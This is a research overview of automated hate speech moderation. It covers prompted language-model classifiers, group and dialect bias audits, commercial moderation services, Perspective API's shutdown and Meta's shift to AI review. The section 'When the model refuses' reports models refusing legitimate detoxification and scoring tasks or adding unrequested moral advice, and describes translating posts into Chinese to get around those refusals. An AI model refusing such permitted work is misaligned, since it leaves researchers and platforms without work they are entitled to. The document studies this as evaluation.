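A *prompted classifier* is a general large language model that receives a post with written instructions and answers with a label, often adding a reason. Unlike new labels or new penalties, it doesn't require another round of training. Its developers have already trained it on a huge collection of text and taught it to follow instructions, so nobody has to collect labelled posts for the task. But it may have learned the same associations between groups and abuse from that text.

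### From a prompt to a label

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the input, or *prompt*, as three pieces of text joined together: an instruction, a policy and the content to judge. An invented example:

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | "Decide whether the post breaks the policy. Give a label and a one-sentence reason." |
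| Policy | "Remove posts that attack people for their race, religion, sex or sexual orientation. Keep posts that only mention a group." |
| Post | "My wife and I are the only gay couple on our street, and the neighbours brought cake." |
| Model's answer | "Keep. The writer describes her own life and attacks nobody." |

The model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of the token that stands for a violation can serve as a score, to which an operator can apply a threshold:

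score = probability of "violation", given the instruction, the policy and the post

Another option is to have the model state its confidence. Wang and Song did this with four models, and the quality of the numbers varied widely. For GLM-5.3-Flash, a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 93% of the time. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash the figure was 78%, and 84% of its wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 0.9. A team that sent only MiniMax's low-confidence answers to human moderators would miss most of its mistakes.

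A prompt can also include more than the post. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* has fields for the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. Such details may not help much, since biographies did little to improve the systems in *MultiPRIDE*.

### When the operator writes the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that an ordinary classifier has to infer a policy from posts that annotators labelled under it. When Meta dropped its rule against comparing women to household objects, a classifier trained on the old labels would have needed new labels and more training. If the classifier were instead a language model with the policy written in its prompt, the operator could delete the rule from the prompt.

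*Classification is a RAG problem* presents a system that looks up the relevant passages of a hate speech policy for each post and checks whether the post violates the policy, rather than whether it is hate speech. Its developers changed which identity groups the system protected by editing the policy, without retraining the system or lowering its overall performance.

The choice of policy can matter more than the choice of model. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) contains two hate speech policies written as prompts. The permissive policy prohibits only posts that explicitly dehumanise people because of a protected characteristic, and allows slurs used without dehumanising intent. The restrictive policy prohibits any slur or derogatory language "regardless of intent" and requires the model to remove a post when in doubt. The permissive policy allows "All the dykes are here tonight" if a woman posts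 it about her friends, but it arguably also allows "No landlord in this town should rent to Muslims", because that post doesn't explicitly dehumanise anyone. The restrictive policy requires the model to remove both posts, along with "A man on the bus called me a dyke and nobody said a word."

A model that removes the woman's report of abuse under the restrictive policy has followed its instructions. The removal still silences her, but it isn't a false positive under that policy. The fault is now in the policy's text, which anyone can read and correct, rather than hidden in 110 million parameters. This is an improvement only if somebody tests the policy on such posts.

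Some developers have trained language models to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The larger of its two versions fits on a single high-end graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, so a platform can use it without sending users' posts to another company. *CoPE* (2025) introduces a smaller open model for the same purpose. Its developers consider general language models too slow, expensive and biased for moderation. Operators can start from ready-made safety policies, which OpenAI published as prompts in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

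OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives scores of 46.3% and 43.6% for the two versions, compared with about 32% for the general models they are based on. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score only 47%. The scores also combine many kinds of harmful content, so they don't show how often the model flags harmless posts about a particular group.

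According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform a reasoning model, and running a reasoning model on every post is slow and expensive. For its own services, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a reasoning model to examine. On a platform that did the same, the reasoning model could correct a small classifier's false alarm on the word "gay", but it would never see the hateful posts the small classifier missed.

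Operators can't assume the model's reasoning is accurate. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song looked for unequal errors in DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. In September 2026, they used a short prompt to ask each model for a label, a confidence and a brief reason for each of the 3,728 *HateCheck* cases. The prompt didn't define hate speech. Balanced accuracy ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%, so no model can have flagged more than 9.4% of the harmless cases. In the 2021 tests, Perspective API and both BERT models flagged more than half of them.

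The comparison between groups used the 421 templates that are identical for all seven groups, 325 hateful and 96 harmless. Most gaps between groups disappeared on the harmless templates. GLM's higher false positive rate for Black people came largely from reclaimed slurs, which the matched templates don't include. The small gap that remained on the matched templates comes from at most five errors.

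The models still missed abuse of some groups more often than abuse of others. The next table shows how much more often each model missed hateful sentences about women than those about the other groups, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women | The same, with a definition in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 6.7 (4.1 to 9.6) |
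| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.5) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 1.5 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | – |

Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women, or about 10% of the templates, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy of the four models but the second-largest gap, so overall accuracy did not reliably indicate the size of the gap. The BERT model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets had the same weakness in 2021, but it was far more severe.

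The models' reasons suggest that they missed some hateful sentences about women by treating them as personal remarks. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as harmless because it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual", but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech because it showed aversion to a group. DeepSeek and GLM made similar distinctions. When these three models missed a sentence about women, they denied in their reasons that it targeted a group, or treated it as a personal matter, in 56% to 73% of cases, compared with at most 7% for correct answers on the same templates.

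In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed, its explanations denied or personalised the attack on women but mentioned protected status for at least one other group. The same contrast appeared in 9 of the 16 templates that DeepSeek missed and 4 of the 6 that GLM missed. Wang and Song identified it by automatically searching for phrases such as "personal dislike" and "an individual", which is a crude way to read an explanation. They also don't assume that a stated reason caused the label, since the model may have produced it afterwards as a justification.

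Some of the sentences mean slightly different things depending on the group named. GLM treated "I really am just going to murder that woman" as exaggerated frustration with an individual, not as hate speech. English speakers say "that woman" about any woman they are angry with, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. Someone could accept that this sentence targets an individual and still want the post removed as a threat. Annotators have similarly disagreed over whether a tweet to a contestant called Kat was sexist or was about the competition. But these differences in meaning can't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

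Wang and Song then expanded the prompt with *HateCheck*'s own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. If the errors had arisen only because the prompt left unclear whether women were a protected group, the definition should have closed the gap. The gap shrank slightly for Hy4 and DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant, and most of the remaining errors came with the same kind of explanation. For example, DeepSeek's explanation for the sentence about murder was that it expressed violent intent toward one woman but did not target her as a member of a protected group.

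The definition did clearly affect the results for immigrants, because it covers national and ethnic origin but doesn't mention immigration status. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. It missed 13 sentences that it had caught without the definition, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. Operators who write such a list should therefore check which groups it leaves out, but including a group doesn't guarantee that the model will protect it.

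Two other kinds of error had little to do with which group a sentence mentioned. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 cases in which someone quotes hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations mentioned the quotation but still gave the quoted words as grounds for the flag. All four models also got the same 26 cases wrong, though only about three would be expected if their errors were independent. Of these 26, 24 were abuse of individuals or of targets that aren't protected groups, such as "You are human garbage", which *HateCheck* counts as harmless. The original prompt gave no definition of hate, and the models seem to have used one closer to toxicity.

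The evidence is limited because *HateCheck*'s sentences are short and artificial. All four models also come from Chinese providers, so models from elsewhere may behave differently. Several of the missed sentences are misspelled versions of one another, and Hy4 tended to miss both versions or neither. The intervals treat templates as independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow. The test set has been public since 2021, and the models may have seen its sentences and labels in training. This would inflate their measured accuracy but is unlikely to explain the gap for women, since the labels for those sentences were also public.

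### Different systems, different scores

A platform's choice of system also affects which groups it protects. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), two dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective API. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. Most sentences combined "all" or "some" with a group and a hostile phrase, often followed by a call to action, and the rest were positive or neutral. They left a definition of hate speech out of the language models' prompts so that the answers would show each model's own standard.

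The average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. This difference says little by itself, because the systems don't share a scale. Judging from their answers, Mistral's service flags posts above 0.63 and OpenAI's flags posts above 0.40, so a score of 0.5 leads to a flag from one and not from the other. Comparing two groups is more informative:

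| System | Average score, hate against "woke people" | Average score, hate against Christians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

For the same hostile phrases, OpenAI's service gave the lowest score of the six for one group and the second-highest for the other. A difference in scale can't explain this change in rank. The service evidently distinguishes between a religion and a political label much more sharply than GPT-4o, which is also from OpenAI.

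A system may be right to treat religious and political groups differently, because religion is a protected characteristic under nearly every definition of hate speech, while political opinion usually isn't. The 125 groups tested also include animal rights activists and people with different levels of education, and the systems disagreed more about such groups than about race, gender or sexual orientation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as hate speech, which a written policy could settle. Disagreement is harder to defend when it concerns groups that every policy protects. For hate against Asian people, for example, average scores ranged from 0.63 to nearly 1 across systems.

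Fasching and Lelkes also estimated, for each group, the score at which a system was as likely as not to call a sentence hate speech. For the language models, this threshold varied by group. Mistral Large's was about 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asian people. Claude and GPT-4o had thresholds close to zero for some slurs, but these estimates are uncertain because the models flagged nearly every sentence with those words, leaving almost none unflagged for comparison.

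Most of the systems gave positive sentences without slurs average scores below 0.02, but Perspective API and Mistral's service gave them averages of about 0.1. Part of that higher average comes from sentences that praise white nationalists or Ku Klux Klan members, which Mistral's service scored above 0.99. A platform might well want to remove these sentences, so they are poor examples of false positives.

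The systems disagreed more about sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one against Black people, Claude scored the sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Neither can be right about every such sentence, because a reader can't tell from the text whether the writer is reclaiming the word or mocking the people it names. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions may score the sentences differently.

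### Tests on African American English

Earlier studies of dialect had trouble separating the effects of grammar from those of swearing. To avoid this problem, Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 short messages in Standard American English and converted each into African American English (AAE), changing only dialect features such as "ain't", the habitual "be" and dropping "is", while keeping the content the same. Between January and March 2026, he had 19 language models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each message was toxic and whether it was angry. The prompts didn't mention dialect.

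Eighteen of the 19 models labelled the African American English (AAE) versions toxic more often, by an average of 9 percentage points. All 19 labelled them angry more often, by an average of 15 points, and this difference was statistically significant for nine models. The gaps were much larger for other judgements, which used a separate set of 15 self-introductions. For example, the share of texts labelled professional in tone was 77 points lower in AAE.

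This is the best evidence that AAE grammar by itself can raise a toxicity rating, and that the problem persists beyond the Twitter datasets. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. With 20 pairs, a 9-point gap amounts to different ratings on about two of them. All the models rated the same pairs, so one AAE version that was harsher than the original could have raised every model's toxicity ratings. All 20 messages also express frustration or confrontation. The gap might be smaller for messages that readers of either dialect have little reason to call toxic, such as "My brother be working late Fridays, so we finna eat without him".

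Batching may also have widened the gap, because each prompt contained ten texts, usually a mixture of both dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models associate AAE tweets with more negative traits than equivalent tweets in Standard American English, and that the difference grows when the two versions appear together. A platform that submits posts one at a time might therefore see a smaller gap than one that batches them to save money.

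The same study found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse for some traits, whereas human annotators in the experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues rated AAE tweets as less offensive when given information about dialect. An operator therefore can't assume that a note about AAE in the policy will help. Further training on matched tweets reduced the models' overall bias, but differences between individual pairs remained.

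In an older study, *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) used software to convert ToxiGen sentences into ten English dialects and had three small language models rate their toxicity. On average, the models' accuracy on a dialect differed from their accuracy on standard English by only two to four percentage points. This doesn't rule out the bias that Törnberg found, because a model could rate harmless dialect sentences too high and toxic ones more accurately, and end up with the same accuracy. Such offsetting changes are possible because the models' ratings matched those of human annotators only about half the time across all the languages tested.

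One possible source of the bias is the training that makes language models helpful. This training often uses a *reward model*, a second model that scores possible answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often gave lower scores to texts in AAE than to matching texts in White mainstream English, and agreed with human preferences less often for the AAE texts. They didn't test whether this makes the resulting language models worse at judging posts.

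None of these studies measured how often a current model, given a platform's policy, flags harmless posts by AAE speakers.

### When the model refuses

Unlike BERT, a prompted classifier can decline to answer. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs in Fasching and Lelkes's study, and the three Gemini models gave usable answers to only 75% to 80% of the questions in Törnberg's dialect experiment because they refused some questions about negative traits. Researchers can leave out the missing answers, but a platform still has to decide what to do with the post. Treating refusals as flags creates false positives when the posts are harmless, while publishing the posts may let the worst abuse through.

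Refusals also depend on whom a post is about. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, had nine models rewrite hateful or offensive posts without the toxicity, a task that should reduce harm. Depending on the model and dataset, they refused, or added unwanted moral advice, in about 3% to 32% of cases. For each type of target, the team calculated a ratio:

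bias ratio = share of the refused posts with that target / share of all posts with that target

Nationality's share of the refused posts was 1.63 times its share of all posts. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. Swearing seemed to matter less than a post's overall toxicity. In HateXplain, the dataset with the most refusals, only about a fifth of the refused posts contained a swear word.

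The ratios don't prove that the name of a group caused the refusals. Refused posts were generally more toxic than the rest, and posts about nationality may have been harsher than posts about gender. Matched sentences like Wang and Song's would separate the two explanations. The team also relied on another language model, Phi-4, to identify the refusals and the targets, and people checked a sample of the refusals.

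Im and colleagues avoided most refusals by translating HateXplain posts into Chinese, having GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translating the results back. This cut the model's refusal rate from 11.8% to 1.1%. They suspect that models refuse less in Chinese because models are worse at recognising unsafe content in that language. This weakness does no harm when the task is to rewrite a post already known to be hateful, but it could cause a classifier that used the same method to miss more abuse.

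## Automated scores in platform moderation and research

An automated score affects users only when a platform acts on it. For example, a platform might publish every post that scores below 0.6, send posts between 0.6 and 0.95 to human reviewers, and immediately remove anything higher. While a post waits for review, the platform may keep it out of recommendations, so few people see it. If the reviewer removes the post, the writer can appeal, and another person reviews it.

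Platforms differ in how much moderation they automate. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann et al.) describes sites where a moderator sees the score and decides every case, others that send a person only the posts near the threshold, and blogs with little money that may automatically delete whatever scores too high. Jigsaw advised Perspective API's users against full automation. Platforms also have milder options than deletion, such as restricting a post to adults, blocking it in some countries, attaching a warning or no longer recommending it. Users will probably notice a deletion and may appeal it, but they may never find out that a post is reaching fewer people.

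### When hateful posts are rare

How much work reviewers have, and how many of the flags they see are wrong, depends heavily on how rare hate speech is. On average, about 0.7% of the randomly chosen tweets examined by Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, were hateful. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and flags only 2% of harmless ones. Reviewers then remove 90% of the hateful posts it flagged, but also 10% of the harmless ones. For 100,000 posts, the result is:

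| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 560 | 1,986 | 2,546 |
| Removed after review | 504 | 199 | 703 |

Only 22% of the flags are correct, although the detector leaves 98% of harmless posts alone. The general formula is:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

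Prevalence is the share of all posts that are hateful. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.56% for half of the flags to be correct, and to 0.06%, or about one harmless post in 1,600, for nine in ten to be correct. Human review helps a great deal, since 72% of the removals are correct, but reviewers have to read 2,546 posts to remove 504 hateful ones, and they still remove 199 harmless posts.

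### A representative day of tweets

Most test sets contain a far higher share of hate speech than a platform does, so this problem doesn't show up in them. Tonneau's team started with all the tweets posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022, about 375 million. They dropped retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. The hateful share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tweets labelled offensive were 2.5 to 19 times as common as those labelled hateful.

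The team tested Perspective API's "identity attack" score, publicly available classifiers and two small language models. They measured *average precision*, which is precision averaged over thresholds ranging from those that catch only a few hateful posts to those that catch them all. Across all systems and samples, average precision was 87.2% on *HateCheck*, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

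Part of this drop occurs because hateful posts make up a much smaller share of HateDay. A program that scored posts at random would have an average precision about equal to that share, which is roughly 69% in HateCheck and 0.7% in HateDay. The systems therefore did much better than chance on the random tweets. This doesn't help moderators much, because they have to deal with hateful and harmless posts in the proportions in which people write them.

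The next table shows the system that did best on the random tweets in each sample.

| Sample | Best system | Average precision, academic datasets | Average precision, random tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | Perspective API | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | Perspective API | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | Public classifier | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | Perspective API | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | Perspective API | 65.5% | 11.1% |
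| Arabic | Perspective API | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | Perspective API | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | Perspective API | 31.4% | 6.5% |
| India | Perspective API | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | Public classifier | 65.7% | 30.9% |
| United States | Perspective API | 58.9% | 12.3% |
| Kenya | Perspective API | 31.6% | 9.1% |

The best systems averaged 23.1% on the five European languages and 9.3% on Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But they did slightly worse on English, which has by far the most labelled data, than on Indonesian and Arabic. Tonneau and colleagues found no significant link between performance and the amount of labelled data, but they found a strong correlation (0.76) between performance and how closely the groups covered by existing datasets matched the groups attacked on Twitter. With just 12 samples, this correlation is only suggestive. The samples also differ in how much hate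 they contain, which affects average precision by itself, and the Kenyan one has only 31 hateful tweets.

Much of the mismatch involves attacks on political groups, which the annotators counted as hate speech. These attacks, including a tweet that called the Greens vermin, made up 66% of the hate speech in the German sample. Most definitions of hate speech don't cover attacks based on political opinion, so a detector that misses these tweets may be correctly applying a different definition.

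On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in a sample were false alarms, offensive but not hateful. Other high-scoring tweets were neutral and some only mentioned hate speech, such as one whose writer asked who had called Ukrainians subhuman.

People would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones with the best public systems. For English, 10% was 5.1 million tweets a day. At the average prevalence of hate, about one in 18 of the reviewed tweets would be hateful. Reviewing 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most samples. The team concludes that platforms should not let public detectors remove posts without human review.

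Platforms' own systems may do better, because they can also use account histories, conversations and user reports. The two language models in the study, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, had only eight billion parameters each, so their poor results are weak evidence of how the much larger models now available would perform.

### An audit of five commercial services

Sites that don't build their own detector can send posts to a commercial service. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues tested five such services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. They could see only the returned scores, not the underlying models. They ran the main tests twice, about three months apart, and got consistent results. The test posts came from four of the datasets described earlier, and about half were hateful and half harmless. Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate followed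 by the false negative rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | Social Bias Inference Corpus | ToxiGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
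| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

OpenAI's false negative rate on ToxiGen was probably about 54%, because the published 33.2% doesn't fit its published accuracy of 70.3%.

The services raised the most false alarms on HateXplain and missed the most hate on ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where much of the hate is implicit. A site shouldn't expect the HateXplain rates on its own posts, because the dataset's builders searched for words from hate lexicons, so its harmless posts are unusually hard to classify. The Civil Comments results overstate the services' accuracy, because the team kept only comments on which all annotators agreed, which are easier to classify. Perspective API had a further advantage there because its developer, Jigsaw, also produced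 the dataset.

Some of the errors come from the threshold. Perspective API missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen sentences, yet its AUC on that dataset was 83%, so it usually gave hateful sentences higher scores than harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it would have caught many more hateful sentences but also raised more false alarms.

The team tested whether group names affected the scores by swapping 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding dominant groups, in 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. Terms for LGBTQ people raised scores in both sets and on all five services. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Terms for Latino people often lowered scores slightly. Amazon's scores changed most with terms for Muslims and Jews, though only in harmless sentences, and swaps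 affected OpenAI's scores the least overall. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences with one of these terms carried a hate label, and a classifier can learn from such an imbalance to treat the term as evidence of hate.

The third test used *Shapley values* to measure how much each word contributed to a wrong answer. The method hides words in different combinations and averages the change in score when one word becomes visible. Suppose a service scores "gay teachers" at 0.55, "gay" alone at 0.45, "teachers" alone at 0.05, and the text with both words hidden at 0.05. Revealing "gay" adds 0.40 if "teachers" is hidden and 0.50 if it is visible, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. By the same calculation, "teachers" contributes 0.05.

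In false alarms on the ToxiGen dataset, the five most influential words for OpenAI's service were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Of the 50 most influential words for Google's service, 26 were identity terms. When services missed hate, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" had often lowered the score. The team analyzed only errors, so the results don't show how often the same words helped a service reach the right answer.

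Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. Neutral sentences that named a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of Perspective API's. Counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9%, depending on the service. The two researchers thought that some of the supposed false positives were hateful, including 13% of Perspective API's, so the published rates partly reflect mistakes by the original annotators.

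Across the tests, the services most often overflagged posts about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people, and tended to miss implicit hate against LGBTQ and disabled people. The worst single result came from Google's service, which flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jews. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 sentences. It also wrongly flagged many posts about Muslims, yet its output barely changed when the researchers swapped the word "Muslim" for another. Related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false flags.

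These results are from 2024, and providers can change a service at any time. OpenAI now offers its moderation model under a name that always points to the latest version, so a site may get different scores for the same post without changing anything.

### What happened to Perspective API

Perspective API shows what such changes can do to research. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 after working with Wikimedia on the problem of abusive comments. It answered in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media. For *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that used or tested it:

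| Use | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Testing it as a detector | 83 |
| Grading the output or testing the safety of language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |

Scores from Jigsaw's service were easy to obtain but hard to interpret. The service read only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. Jigsaw also adjusted the scores using a collection in which half of the comments were toxic. Even if a score of 0.8 had meant an 80% chance of toxicity in such a collection, a comment with that score would have had only about a 4% chance of being toxic on a site where one in 100 comments is toxic. Scores weren't comparable between languages either. The service gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

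Jigsaw had to retrain the model periodically because slurs and coded insults change, but users couldn't keep an older version, and Jigsaw didn't announce every update. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them abusively. About 10,000 openings had changed from toxic to harmless and 232 from harmless to toxic, so the number of toxic openings had fallen by 49%, although the texts were the same. The ranking of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity benchmark also changed. A researcher who scored a forum's posts before and after such an update could have wrongly concluded that its users had become less abusive.

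Google and DeepMind have both reported using Perspective API to flag and remove text before training a language model. Because the tool overflags African American English, reclaimed slurs and posts about LGBTQ people, this filtering removes a disproportionate share of such text. A model trained on the remainder has fewer harmless examples of this language to learn from and may handle it less well. If researchers then grade the model with Perspective API, they can't detect this loss, because a model that avoids the word "gay" will get a lower toxicity score.

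Hartmann and colleagues describe this as a loop that amplifies the tool's errors. The reasoning is sound, but they acknowledge that their case rests on qualitative evidence and a review of papers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The service will stop after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It will not help users move to another service. A publisher that relied on Coral's default threshold of 0.8 will have to find a replacement and choose a new threshold, because a threshold of 0.8 on a different detector will not flag the same comments.

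When Perspective API closes, researchers will lose the means to check a decade of results. To preserve some of that ability, Hartmann's team has published the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and has asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new detector with Perspective API on those texts, but it has no scores for new posts or reworded sentences. Unless Jigsaw releases the models, nobody outside Google will be able to repeat the identity-swap test on Perspective API after it closes.

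Detoxify, the open alternative that researchers use most, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and covers seven languages. According to its documentation, it rates swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's intent.

### Meta's move to language models

Meta, the largest social media company, is replacing much of its human review with language models. The change followed a decision in January 2025 to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. By August of that year, Meta had cut its enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). This drop need not mean better judgement, because a company that removes far less will also make fewer wrong removals, as Social Media Today points out.

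In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside moderation firms. It built the new tools on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The company expects them to work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and to account for slang and the habits of small subcultures. People will still write the rules, evaluate the systems and make the riskiest decisions, such as whether to grant appeals over disabled accounts.

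The early results in the announcement concerned scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, and had little to do with hate speech. For solicitation, the new systems caught twice as many violations as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. A message offering sex for money is probably easier to recognise than a reclaimed slur, so these results don't show how the systems handle posts whose meaning depends on who is speaking.

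In June, the *Financial Times* reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta, and that the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Some employees said the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The models had learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. This could reproduce an old gap, because those examples would not include wrongly removed posts that users never appealed.

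Meta employees told *The Guardian* in November that the change had been "a mess", according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected, even if they knew someone at the company. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations than people did. It had given the same figures in June.

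Meta's figures and the employees' accounts could both be true. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 800 on English posts and 200 on posts in other languages. If language models make 620 and 250 on the same posts, the total falls by 13%, but mistakes on posts in other languages rise by 25%. Meta's figures are averages, without a breakdown by language, type of violation or group, and Meta chose and ran the tests. The employees describe cases that averages don't show, but they give no counts, and people whose teams have shrunk may be more inclined to notice failures than successes.

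Platforms usually keep their own detectors private, as Tonneau and colleagues note. Independent evidence on how errors differ between groups therefore comes from systems that outsiders can query, such as the five commercial services and the language models that Wang and Song tested. These audits give good reason to check Meta's systems for the same gaps, but they can't show whether Meta's systems have them.

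### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Some critics fear missed abuse more than wrong removals. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that weaker moderation is dangerous in countries where online abuse has quickly turned into persecution offline. It also cites a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common on X, and those for transgender people 62% more common, after Elon Musk's takeover and the cuts to its safety teams. APC wants platforms to keep their safety staff and does not ask them to accept more false alarms. Its concern about violence still supports a low threshold for removal, because a platform can restore a wrongly removed post but cannot undo an attack that a post incited.

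A simple rule from decision theory makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the probability that a post is hateful, M the harm of missing a hateful post and F the harm of flagging a harmless one. Flagging does less expected harm than leaving the post alone if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a hateful post and wrongly flagging a harmless one are equally harmful, the platform should flag posts that are more than 50% likely to be hateful. If missing a call for violence is ten times as harmful as a wrong flag, the threshold should be 1/11, or about 9%. Most posts just above that threshold would be harmless, but flagging them would still be the better choice. This rule works only if the classifier's scores are true probabilities, and most classifiers' scores are not.

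The case for fewer false positives is that they do more harm than it first appears, because wrongful removals repeatedly affect the same people. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which disabled creators censored themselves or left platforms after their posts about disability were wrongly removed. Removing counterspeech also silences people who are responding to abuse. Because hateful posts are rare, a low threshold for flagging posts fills the review queue with harmless ones, so a real threat may wait longer for a reviewer.

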